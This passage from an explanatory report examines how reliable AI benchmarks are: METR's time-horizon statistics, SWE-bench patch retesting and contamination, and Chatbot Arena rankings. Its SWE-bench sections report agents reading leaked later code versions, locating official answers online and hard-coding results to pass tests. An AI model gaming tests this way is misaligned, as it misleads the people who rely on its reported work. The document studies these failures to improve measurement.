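| Constant failure rate | 10 minutes | 3.9 hours | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 37 seconds | 1.8 hours | 20% |
| Logistic, β = 0.83 | 2.9 minutes | 2.3 hours | 24% |

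It was unclear from Hamilton's data whether the Weibull or the logistic was right. Each fitted better for half of the models, and the logistic was slightly ahead overall. But Ord noted that the Weibull's 99% horizons were about a twentieth as long as the logistic's. He slightly preferred the Weibull on theoretical grounds and concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

Adding more tasks of the same kind would help only slowly. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, and that far fewer than 1% could be faulty. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

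In March 2026, METR included Hamilton's Weibull curve in a review of its own methods. For Claude Opus 4.6, the Weibull curve gave a 50% horizon of about 11 hours, compared with 12 for the logistic curve. Both gave an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, and they predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well.

Ord may have conceded more than he needed to. A footnote in his original paper warned that mixing easy and hard tasks can produce an apparent fall in the failure rate. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The model would complete 72% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate based on that result would predict 4% success at ten hours, but the model would complete 25%, because nearly all the successes come from the easier group. The failure rate is constant within each group but seems to fall in the combined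 results. Hamilton's finding is good evidence against using one half-life for the whole suite, but it is not good evidence that models become more dependable the longer they work.

### Four growth curves through the same points

A statistical reanalysis on the forum LessWrong in 2026, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, dealt with that variation in difficulty directly. Its author used item response theory, which test designers developed to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of exam questions. For a model with ability θ and a task with difficulty d,

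p = σ(a(θ − d)).

The slope parameter a measures how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. It varies between tasks here, rather than between models as in METR's method. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time but also includes a random amount for each task, because tasks that take a person equally long may not be equally hard for a model. The random part was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long.

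The author then fitted four curves for how ability grows with release date. A straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve means growth that keeps accelerating, a power law can do either, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted the data almost equally well. These are the forecasts for when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years, a level associated with AI that could fully automate coding:

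| Growth curve | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

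The choice of curve moves the later date by two and a half years, even excluding the curve that almost never gets there. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate for recent models.

A METR researcher replied that the post had left out models going back to 2019, which would probably favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. The author added the older models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. But the data now had a visible bend that none of the smooth curves followed closely.

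Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, later tried two straight lines joined at a bend. The bend fitted best in early 2024, and growth was over seven times as steep after it. But the bent line fitted only slightly better than a single straight one, and he called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

METR explains on its web page why it uses an exponential trend. In its 2025 paper, an exponential fitted much better than either a constant yearly gain in hours or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects a levelling-off curve because it has seen no slowdown. These are good reasons to dismiss the extremes, but they don't rule out mild acceleration, which is enough to bring the forecasts forward by years.

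The post's intervals are also too narrow, as its author acknowledged, because the model treated the human times as exact. The author believed that only the averages were available. Korenblit reported that the individual attempts were in METR's public repository and used them to model the uncertainty. The times had a long tail of very slow attempts, which a log-normal distribution fitted better than the Weibull distribution the author had suggested.

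### Typical and marginal 80% horizons

The same post claimed that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. The argument depends on two meanings of "80% success":

- The typical horizon is the length at which a model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for that length.
- The marginal horizon is the length at which a model completes 80% of all tasks of that length, easy and hard together.

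Suppose one-hour tasks are divided equally into easy, average and hard, and a model completes 98%, 80% and 25% of them, respectively. It completes 80% of the tasks of average difficulty but only 68% of all one-hour tasks, so the tasks would have to be shorter for it to complete 80% overall. At 50%, the two definitions agree, because the easy tasks raise the overall rate by as much as the hard ones lower it. With the same spread of difficulty, the model would complete 92%, 50% and 8% of the tasks, which average 50%.

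The marginal horizon is more useful to someone who knows how long a task is but not how hard it will be for the model. The author calculated a marginal 80% horizon of about 6 minutes for the best models and 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which METR's figure was 15 minutes. The author assumed that METR reported something like the typical horizon and had therefore overstated what models could do.

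METR's researchers disagreed. When METR fits its curve, the points near one hour include every attempt at every task of about that length. Hard tasks are therefore already in the data, and they make the curve flatter and the 80% horizon shorter. METR never calculates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, so it can't report a typical horizon. For the most recent model in the comparison, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, compared with 110 minutes for the post's typical horizon and 5 minutes for its marginal one.

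Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian model, also using the marginal definition. His 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, not a tenth as long. He suspected that the post had mistaken errors in estimated task times for real differences in difficulty, and that this had pushed its marginal horizon down. Many long tasks have only an estimated human time, and he recalled that perhaps 60% of such estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. If a researcher estimates that a 30-minute task takes two hours, it will look unusually easy for its length.

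The post's author accepted that METR's method did not give the typical horizon, but doubted that it gave the marginal one either, and said that any estimate of 80% horizons from the public data would depend heavily on prior assumptions. METR's later review suggests that its researchers were closer to the truth. One curve in the review is a local regression, which follows the success rate of tasks near each length. It comes close to the marginal definition because it doesn't assume a logistic shape or separate easy tasks from hard ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, it gives an 80% horizon of a little under 70 minutes, and the logistic gives about 70. A tenfold error should have shown up in that comparison. The remaining criticism is that 80% horizons are much less certain than 50% ones.

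### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

The best models of 2025 had horizons of roughly one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, pointed out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Only six were between two and four hours long, and most of those were cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours and none of the six longer ones, which helps explain why its 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The post suggested that Anthropic might have avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons, in which case its horizon partly reflected company policy.

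The task topics were public, so a developer could also raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. The post presented no evidence that any company had done so deliberately. But with so few tasks, one or two extra successes could noticeably change a model's horizon.

The author also argued that the exponential trend came almost automatically from the method, and recovered nearly the same trend using only each model's overall accuracy and a fixed slope of 0.7. A METR employee agreed that the logistic curve wasn't essential, and showed that another curve also gave exponential growth. The employee attributed this to the tasks being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length, while the models' scores rise at a roughly steady rate. For example, if the tasks fell into ten equal-sized groups, with tasks in each group taking twice as long as those in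 the group before, ten more percentage points of accuracy would double the horizon.

That makes the horizon look more dramatic than the scores behind it. One commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% and GPT-5 scored 70%, yet Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long. But the method doesn't guarantee the trend, because accuracy may not keep rising at a steady rate.

The post's author also thought that the link between task length and success would look very different without the very short SWAA tasks. But a reader ran METR's code without them and got almost the same slope, although length now explained 51% of the variation in success rates instead of 83%. The author admitted that it would have been better to check. Another reader estimated the horizons with local regression and found a similar trend with wider intervals.

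In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Changing the tasks therefore affected some estimates more than any alternative curve outsiders had proposed for the 50% horizon.

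### Measuring models against people

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* used the same data to argue that METR's chart understates progress. People fail long tasks too. The post therefore measured the length at which a model stops being more reliable than METR's human testers, which is where their two logistic curves cross. Writing M and H for the 50% horizons of the model and the people, and β_M and β_H for their slopes, the crossing point t satisfies

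log t = (β_M log M − β_H log H)/(β_M − β_H).

The task length up to which models outperformed the human testers doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but outperformed the testers on tasks up to 4.5 hours long. The post projected that models would overtake the testers at every task length by about September 2026.

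The time at which the human and model curves cross grows so fast because the denominator in its formula is the difference between their slopes. In METR's data, the human curve passes through roughly 50% at 1.5 hours and 22% at 16 hours. If GPT-5's curve crosses it at 4.5 hours, GPT-5's slope is about 0.88. With the same 50% horizon, a slope of 0.7 would move the crossing to 9 hours, and a slope of 0.6 would move it to about 76 hours.

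The slope is also the parameter METR's data determine least well. In METR's March review, a single slope shared by all models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each. The human curve is doubtful too, since METR says its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Comparing models with people is sensible, but the 1.9-month doubling time relies on the weakest parts of the dataset.

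### A penalty that flattened the curves

METR's own review began with a mistake in its code. Until 3 March 2026, the code didn't simply maximise the likelihood. For each model, it maximised

10 × log-likelihood − β².

Subtracting β² penalises steep curves. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to stop a fit from following noise too closely, but this one made every curve slightly too flat. Suppose a strong model completes 80% of one-hour tasks. Its curve falls to 50% at four hours with a slope of 1, but at 5.7 hours with a slope of 0.8, so the flatter curve gives a longer horizon. For a weak model that completes 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 15 minutes to under 11.

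The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The mistake had tended to shorten the horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, which exaggerated the growth between them. METR kept the penalty in the code but now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, which makes the penalty negligible.

METR's review doesn't name the person who found the mistake, nor does METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which lists only "a modelling error correction". An outsider could have found it, since the analysis code and run results were public, whereas only DeepMind had the analysis code for Chinchilla.

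### How firm is a 12-hour horizon?

METR then tested how much its results depended on other choices. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive, because the model's horizon was close to the length of the longest tasks and few results showed where its success rate fell. The standard fit put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
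|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Use one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Use private tasks only and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The 50% horizon in the second row is shorter even though performance is better, because the logistic fit heavily penalises failures that the curve predicted were very unlikely. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If it gives a model a 99.9% chance of success and the model fails, the log-likelihood drops by 6.9, compared with 3.0 if the curve had predicted 95%. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing those failures allowed a steeper curve and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to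 over two hours.

METR tried 11 alternatives to its standard curve. Some capped success at 99.5%, and others made no assumption about the curve's shape. To compare them, METR repeatedly left out one family of tasks, refitted each curve and predicted the missing results. The logistic with a shared slope did best on both measures of error, so the 8-hour estimate is at least as well supported as the 12-hour one.

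#### Noise in the human times

METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest therefore probably include many whose lengths were overestimated, just as the top scorers in an exam include some who were lucky. This tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

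METR cannot remove this noise, so it added more and watched what happened:

1. It multiplied the task lengths by random errors similar to those it thought were already there, and refitted the curve to 200 such datasets.
2. It repeated this with different amounts of noise and measured how the horizon grew.
3. It extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise at all.

The last step extrapolates beyond what METR could observe, and doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR therefore treats the corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes as a rough guide. In a more cautious test, METR capped every task length at eight hours, which shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

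#### The public tasks

Leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than about 10% for most models, but lowered it by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of tasks in which the model has to optimise AI research code. Opus 4.6 passed two of these tasks every time, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 had passed one of them half the time and had never passed the other.

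A developer could have trained on these tasks, since their solutions are public. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also did well on other optimisation problems. METR's explanation seems the most likely, namely that the model is good at this kind of work and the suite is small enough for a few tasks to affect the result.

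Nearly all of METR's alternatives shortened the horizon, so 12 hours was probably too high. The effect on forecasts is modest. If horizons double every four months, the gap between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes amounts to less than five months of progress.

### What needed METR's own access

An outsider could have produced most of that table. The run results cover both public and private tasks, and METR has said which are public, so anyone could leave those out and refit the curve. The results file doesn't show whether Anthropic had trained on the public tasks, but METR could ask the company and test the model.

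The file also doesn't show whether a model that passed a task actually did it. METR searches the records of each run for "reward hacks", in which a model exploits the scoring program without doing the task, and several people review the suspicious cases before final scoring. When METR revised the suite in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. Outsiders who refit the old results include those faults but can't see them.

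Testing the effect of the software that runs the models required new runs. METR replaced its own system, Vivaria, with Inspect, built by the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the original tasks with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect. All the differences in horizon were within the confidence intervals, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. Anyone comparing horizons from different systems could not have corrected for this with the results alone.

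Other objections concern what METR chose to measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the software tasks contrived and the human testers "an exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. Refitting can show how much the numbers vary within that sample, as Korenblit did, but measuring how other testers would perform requires hiring them. METR itself says that experts at AI laboratories would be faster than its testers, and that an employee who already knew the project would need less time than the recorded lengths suggest.

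### After the old suite ran out

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Fitting a better curve could not have fixed this, because the suite had no task longer than 30 hours.

METR published a new round of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

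Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is about two doublings from 40 hours, so at that rate models would reach it around the middle of 2027. That is too early to fit the straight-line forecast but within the range of the accelerating ones. The comparison is imperfect because those forecasts were based on the older tasks.

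Results on real work may follow a different trend. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the task horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

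## SWE-bench: retesting submitted patches and reading agent logs

METR's public results show whether a model passed a task, but not what it wrote. Anyone can download and retest the code that AI systems submitted to SWE-bench, a widely used test of AI programming. Researchers who did this in 2024 and 2025 found hundreds of wrong answers that the benchmark had counted as right. In 2026, OpenAI reported that the tests for many of the hardest problems rejected correct answers, and it stopped using the main version of the benchmark.

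### How SWE-bench marks an answer

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each comes from an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) that was posted on the code-sharing site GitHub and later resolved by a human developer. According to Epoch AI, the model gets only the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix. It must write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

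The benchmark then runs two sets of tests the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue. The other already passes on the old code and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch counts only if it passes every test. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

Most later work uses a smaller set of problems, either SWE-bench Lite, which has 300, or SWE-bench Verified, which has 500. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. To choose its problems, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original ones and removed those with vague descriptions or unfair tests.

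Teams submit agents to the benchmark's leaderboards. An agent is a language model with software that lets it search files, edit code and run commands. Most teams also put their patches in a public archive, which makes reanalysis unusually easy. A patch is the complete answer, so outsiders can run new tests on it without the model.

### Patches that pass but are wrong

In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan and colleagues read the passing patches of one agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, and compared them with the developers' fixes. For about a third of the patches, the issue or its comments contained the solution. Nearly as many passed only because the tests were weak.

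In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developer changed while fixing the issue, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another file tests. Wang and colleagues first ran all the developers' tests, and 68 of the 877 patches failed. One was a patch for Django, a web framework, that broke the decoding of stored session data.

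They then looked for mistakes that none of the developers' tests would catch. They gave a language model the AI's patch and the developer's fix, and asked it to write a test that one would pass and the other would fail. To exclude tests with random results, they ran each one 20 times on both versions. This method, PatchDiff, found a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

| Agent | Reported score | After running all developer tests | Without any patch that PatchDiff flagged |
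|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 62.2% | 57.0% | 44.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 60.2% | 55.6% | 40.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% | 49.2% | 38.6% |

The last column is too strict to be a corrected score, since a patch can differ from the developer's fix and still be right. Wang and colleagues therefore checked 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and couldn't tell for the other 51, usually because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question.

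They extrapolated from the 22 wrong patches, added wrong patches that only the developers' tests had caught, and estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points (the abstract gives 6.2). If all 51 undecided patches were also wrong, the same calculation would put the inflation at about 18 points. The vagueness of the issues therefore adds more uncertainty than the sample size does.

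#### A patch that removed the safety check

One of the wrong patches came from CodeStory and was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy lets users create a point such as (1, 2), but rejects points with imaginary coordinates. A user had reported that when automatic evaluation was switched off, SymPy also rejected (1, 2), with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted".

The fault was in the check, which called a function, `im()`, to get the imaginary part of each coordinate and raised an error if Python treated the result as true. With evaluation off, `im()` returned something that Python always treats as true, even when the imaginary part was zero. The developer changed the check to raise an error only if the imaginary part was known to be nonzero.

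CodeStory's agent put the whole check under the condition `if evaluate:`, so it didn't run when evaluation was off. SymPy now accepted (1, 2), and the patch passed the benchmark's tests. But SymPy also accepted (*i*, 1), which it should have rejected. PatchDiff generated a test that tried to create this point with evaluation off, and the developer's version raised the error but CodeStory's didn't.

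The patch did what the user asked but broke a protection that had worked before. Half of the 22 wrong patches were of this kind. *SWE-ABS* (2026) calls this kind of weakness in the tests a semantic blind spot, meaning that they accept behaviour that looks right without checking what the code is supposed to guarantee. It distinguishes this from a coverage gap, where the tests never run the affected code.

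#### New tests for the whole leaderboard

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) retested far more agents, using the archived patches of 44 agents on SWE-bench Lite and 45 on Verified from the leaderboards as of 15 December 2024. GPT-4o wrote extra tests for each problem, at an average cost of $1.60. When an agent's patch and the developer's fix gave different results, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

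In one example, the plotting library Seaborn had to fit a curve to data with missing values. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the two columns then had different lengths. The original test had missing values in both columns, so the patch passed. It failed a new test in which only x had a missing value.

Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests for 36 problems, 13 of which were in both sets. They also found that the parser, the program that reads the test results, could mistake a comment for the name of a test when a result was spread over two lines. Correcting the parser changed the list of required tests for more than half of the problems in each set, but it changed the verdict on few patches.

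Altogether, they relabelled 176 passing patches on Lite and 169 on Verified as failures, or about four per agent. This lowers the average score by 1.3 points on Lite and 0.8 on Verified.

Those corrections are much smaller than the ones Wang and colleagues proposed. Both studies started from a score of 53.0% for the same version of OpenHands. Yu and colleagues lowered it to 51.8% using extra tests from GPT-4o, while Wang and colleagues lowered it to 49.2% by running all the developers' tests. The GPT-4o tests evidently missed many faults that the projects' existing tests would have caught, so the archive probably contains well over 345 wrong patches.

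### What the logs showed

Even perfect tests can't show how an agent arrived at its patch. The projects in SWE-bench use Git, which stores every earlier version of the code. The benchmark was meant to hide all versions created after the issue was reported, including the developer's fix, but in 2025 people reading agents' logs found that some agents had looked up later versions.

Retesting the patches could not have revealed the problem, because an agent that copies the developer's fix will pass any fair test. The benchmark's maintainers called the problem an ordinary bug and corrected it. They said only more recent models seemed to have exploited it, and suggested that training might have taught those models to look for such shortcuts.

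Researchers can find leaks in the logs, but they need new runs to measure how much the leaks raised the scores, because an agent that looked up an answer might have solved the problem anyway. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports one such test on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified. When researchers blocked access to leaked solutions, 186 of one model's passes became failures, and only 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should produce about as many changes in each direction, so most of the 186 probably depended on the leaks. Blocking code-hosting sites may also have cut off some legitimate help, such as documentation.

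#### Searching thousands of logs

A single log can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so researchers now use language models to search them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and published all the logs. They searched some of them with a tool called Docent:

1. The researchers write a rubric that describes a type of behaviour, such as looking for the benchmark's answers online.
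2. A language model reads each log and flags those that match.
3. The researchers read a sample of the flagged logs to see how often the model was right.

The last step measures precision, the share of flags that are correct, but not how many cases the model missed. Suppose the model flags 100 of 1,600 logs and a check suggests that 90 are right. If the researchers also read 100 of the 1,500 unflagged logs and find two cases, the model has probably missed about 30. It would then have found 90 of 120 cases, or three quarters. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of flagged logs, so their findings are good evidence that a behaviour occurred but weaker evidence of how often it did.

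On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases in which an agent located the official answer on the dataset site Hugging Face or in a paper. On two scientific programming benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible-looking results directly into their code to pass the tests. The logs also showed unfair failures. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on these three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

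The most serious discovery was that Kapoor and colleagues had themselves used an agent whose built-in examples included real test questions. The agent came from the official code of TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, and they discarded all of the agent's results. They also ran agents on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, but did not search those logs.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

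Real projects also hold patches to a higher standard than passing the tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's published runs of five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether an AI or a person had written a patch.

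The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68%, although their projects had merged all 47. METR treated 68% as the highest rate an AI could reasonably reach and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model whose patches maintainers would accept for 34% of the issues scored 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

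Some patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they didn't resolve the issue or broke other code. The 24 points therefore cover more than the 6.4 points Wang and colleagues estimated, so the two figures don't conflict. METR also warns that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers can revise their work after a review. It does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable patches.

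METR found weaker evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the automatic ones, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is too uncertain to support any conclusion about the trend.

### OpenAI withdraws its own benchmark

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, reported that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description.

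In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test for Pylint, a program that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. For example, one SymPy fix had resolved three issues, but the model was given only one of them.

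The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems OpenAI selected. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole set, though the 362 problems OpenAI didn't select may also contain faults. If nobody could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems or solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem. All three could reproduce at least some fixes or descriptions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem from its ID alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests needed a setting that the issue didn't explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django.

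OpenAI did not estimate the net effect of unfair tests, which lower scores, and contamination, which raises them. But it concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected real improvements in programming. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as the replacement less than five months after making it. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. Neither review covered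 the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

The best pass rate on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes, but by the lower count only 531 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests that accept incomplete solutions could account for about 30 of these. The model passed the other 26 or more despite unfair tests or unclear instructions, perhaps because it guessed well or already knew the solution.

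*SWE-Bench Pro V2* tries to repair the benchmark by having experts audit every task. Its developers discard any task with faulty tests and never change a hidden test to match the instructions.

### How much outsiders had already shown

Outsiders had reported several of these problems well before OpenAI's audits. *SWE-Bench+* described leaked solutions and weak tests in 2024. In June 2025, *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* warned that many of the issues predated the models' training cutoffs, so the models might have seen the solutions. OpenAI added direct evidence that current models remembered some of those solutions.

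OpenAI's main finding in February, that many tests rejected correct solutions, was mostly new for Verified. OpenAI had seen the same fault in the original SWE-bench and created Verified partly to remove it. The outside studies were unlikely to notice that the fault remained, because they retested patches that had passed, while OpenAI examined problems that its model tended to fail. Subtracting the outside studies' 6.4 points from a score therefore wouldn't correct for correct solutions that the tests rejected.

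METR looked briefly at both kinds. Its maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one of them. That seems to contradict OpenAI's finding, but with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR also reviewed particular patches, whereas OpenAI assessed the tests, and a test can be unfair to some correct solutions even if the patch under review was bad.

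Outsiders could have found the unfair tests earlier, since the tests, issues and human fixes were all public. Yu and colleagues noted that the agents on the leaderboard had together solved 81.6% of Verified, and the 92 unsolved problems would have been a natural place to look. Wang and colleagues came close to finding them when they identified 51 patches they couldn't judge because the issues were too vague. A full audit would still have been expensive, as OpenAI's required more than 800 reviews by experienced engineers.

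### Scores moved more than rankings

The patch studies lowered scores but did not greatly change which agents ranked highest. CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands stayed in the same order after both of Wang and colleagues' checks, although the gap between the last two shrank from 7.2 points to 2.2 when every flagged patch was excluded.

Yu and colleagues reported changes in 18 of 44 ranks on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified. Most of the changes were small. On Lite, the top six kept their places and no agent moved more than three positions. At the top of Verified, Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, so Amazon's lead of 55.0% to 54.2% became a tie at 53.6%. A score near 55% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so Amazon's lead was weak evidence of a better agent even before the correction.

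Judging patches by a different standard could reorder models with similar scores. In METR's sample, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality. Contamination and leaks could have a larger effect, because some models may remember more solutions or look them up more often. OpenAI published no corrected scores for the models it examined, so its audits don't show whether the ranking of frontier models would change.

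## Chatbot Arena and the variants that were not published

Chatbot Arena, one of the most influential leaderboards in AI, asks members of the public which of two answers they prefer. In 2025, a team led by researchers at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, reported that large developers had been privately testing many versions of their models there and could choose which scores to publish.

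### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both answers as bad, and only afterwards learns which models wrote them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that the platform chooses the two models and changes how often each model appears. Researchers from UC Berkeley and several other universities launched the Arena in 2023, and in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) they described their ranking method and promised to release 100,000 votes. The organisation behind it later took the name LMArena, and its site is now called Arena.

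A plain win rate would flatter a model that had mostly met weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and online games. Each model has a rating R, and

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The estimated probability that one model beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their ratings. The Arena picks the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so it can compare two models that were never paired, as long as they have opponents in common.

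For the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 1525 points and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1507. The 18-point gap gives Gemini a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−18/400)), or about 53%, against Claude. A 100-point gap would give 64%, and a 400-point gap 91%. The two ratings had margins of ±9 and ±8. If those errors are independent, the gap is 18 ± 12 points and Gemini's win rate is between 51% and 54%.

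The margins depend mainly on the number of votes. For evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 347/√n points after n votes, so it takes roughly 1,200 votes to bring the error down to 10 points.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, in April 2025. Its announcement, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, cited an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That score put Meta second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The ranked model was not the one users could download, though many assumed it was.

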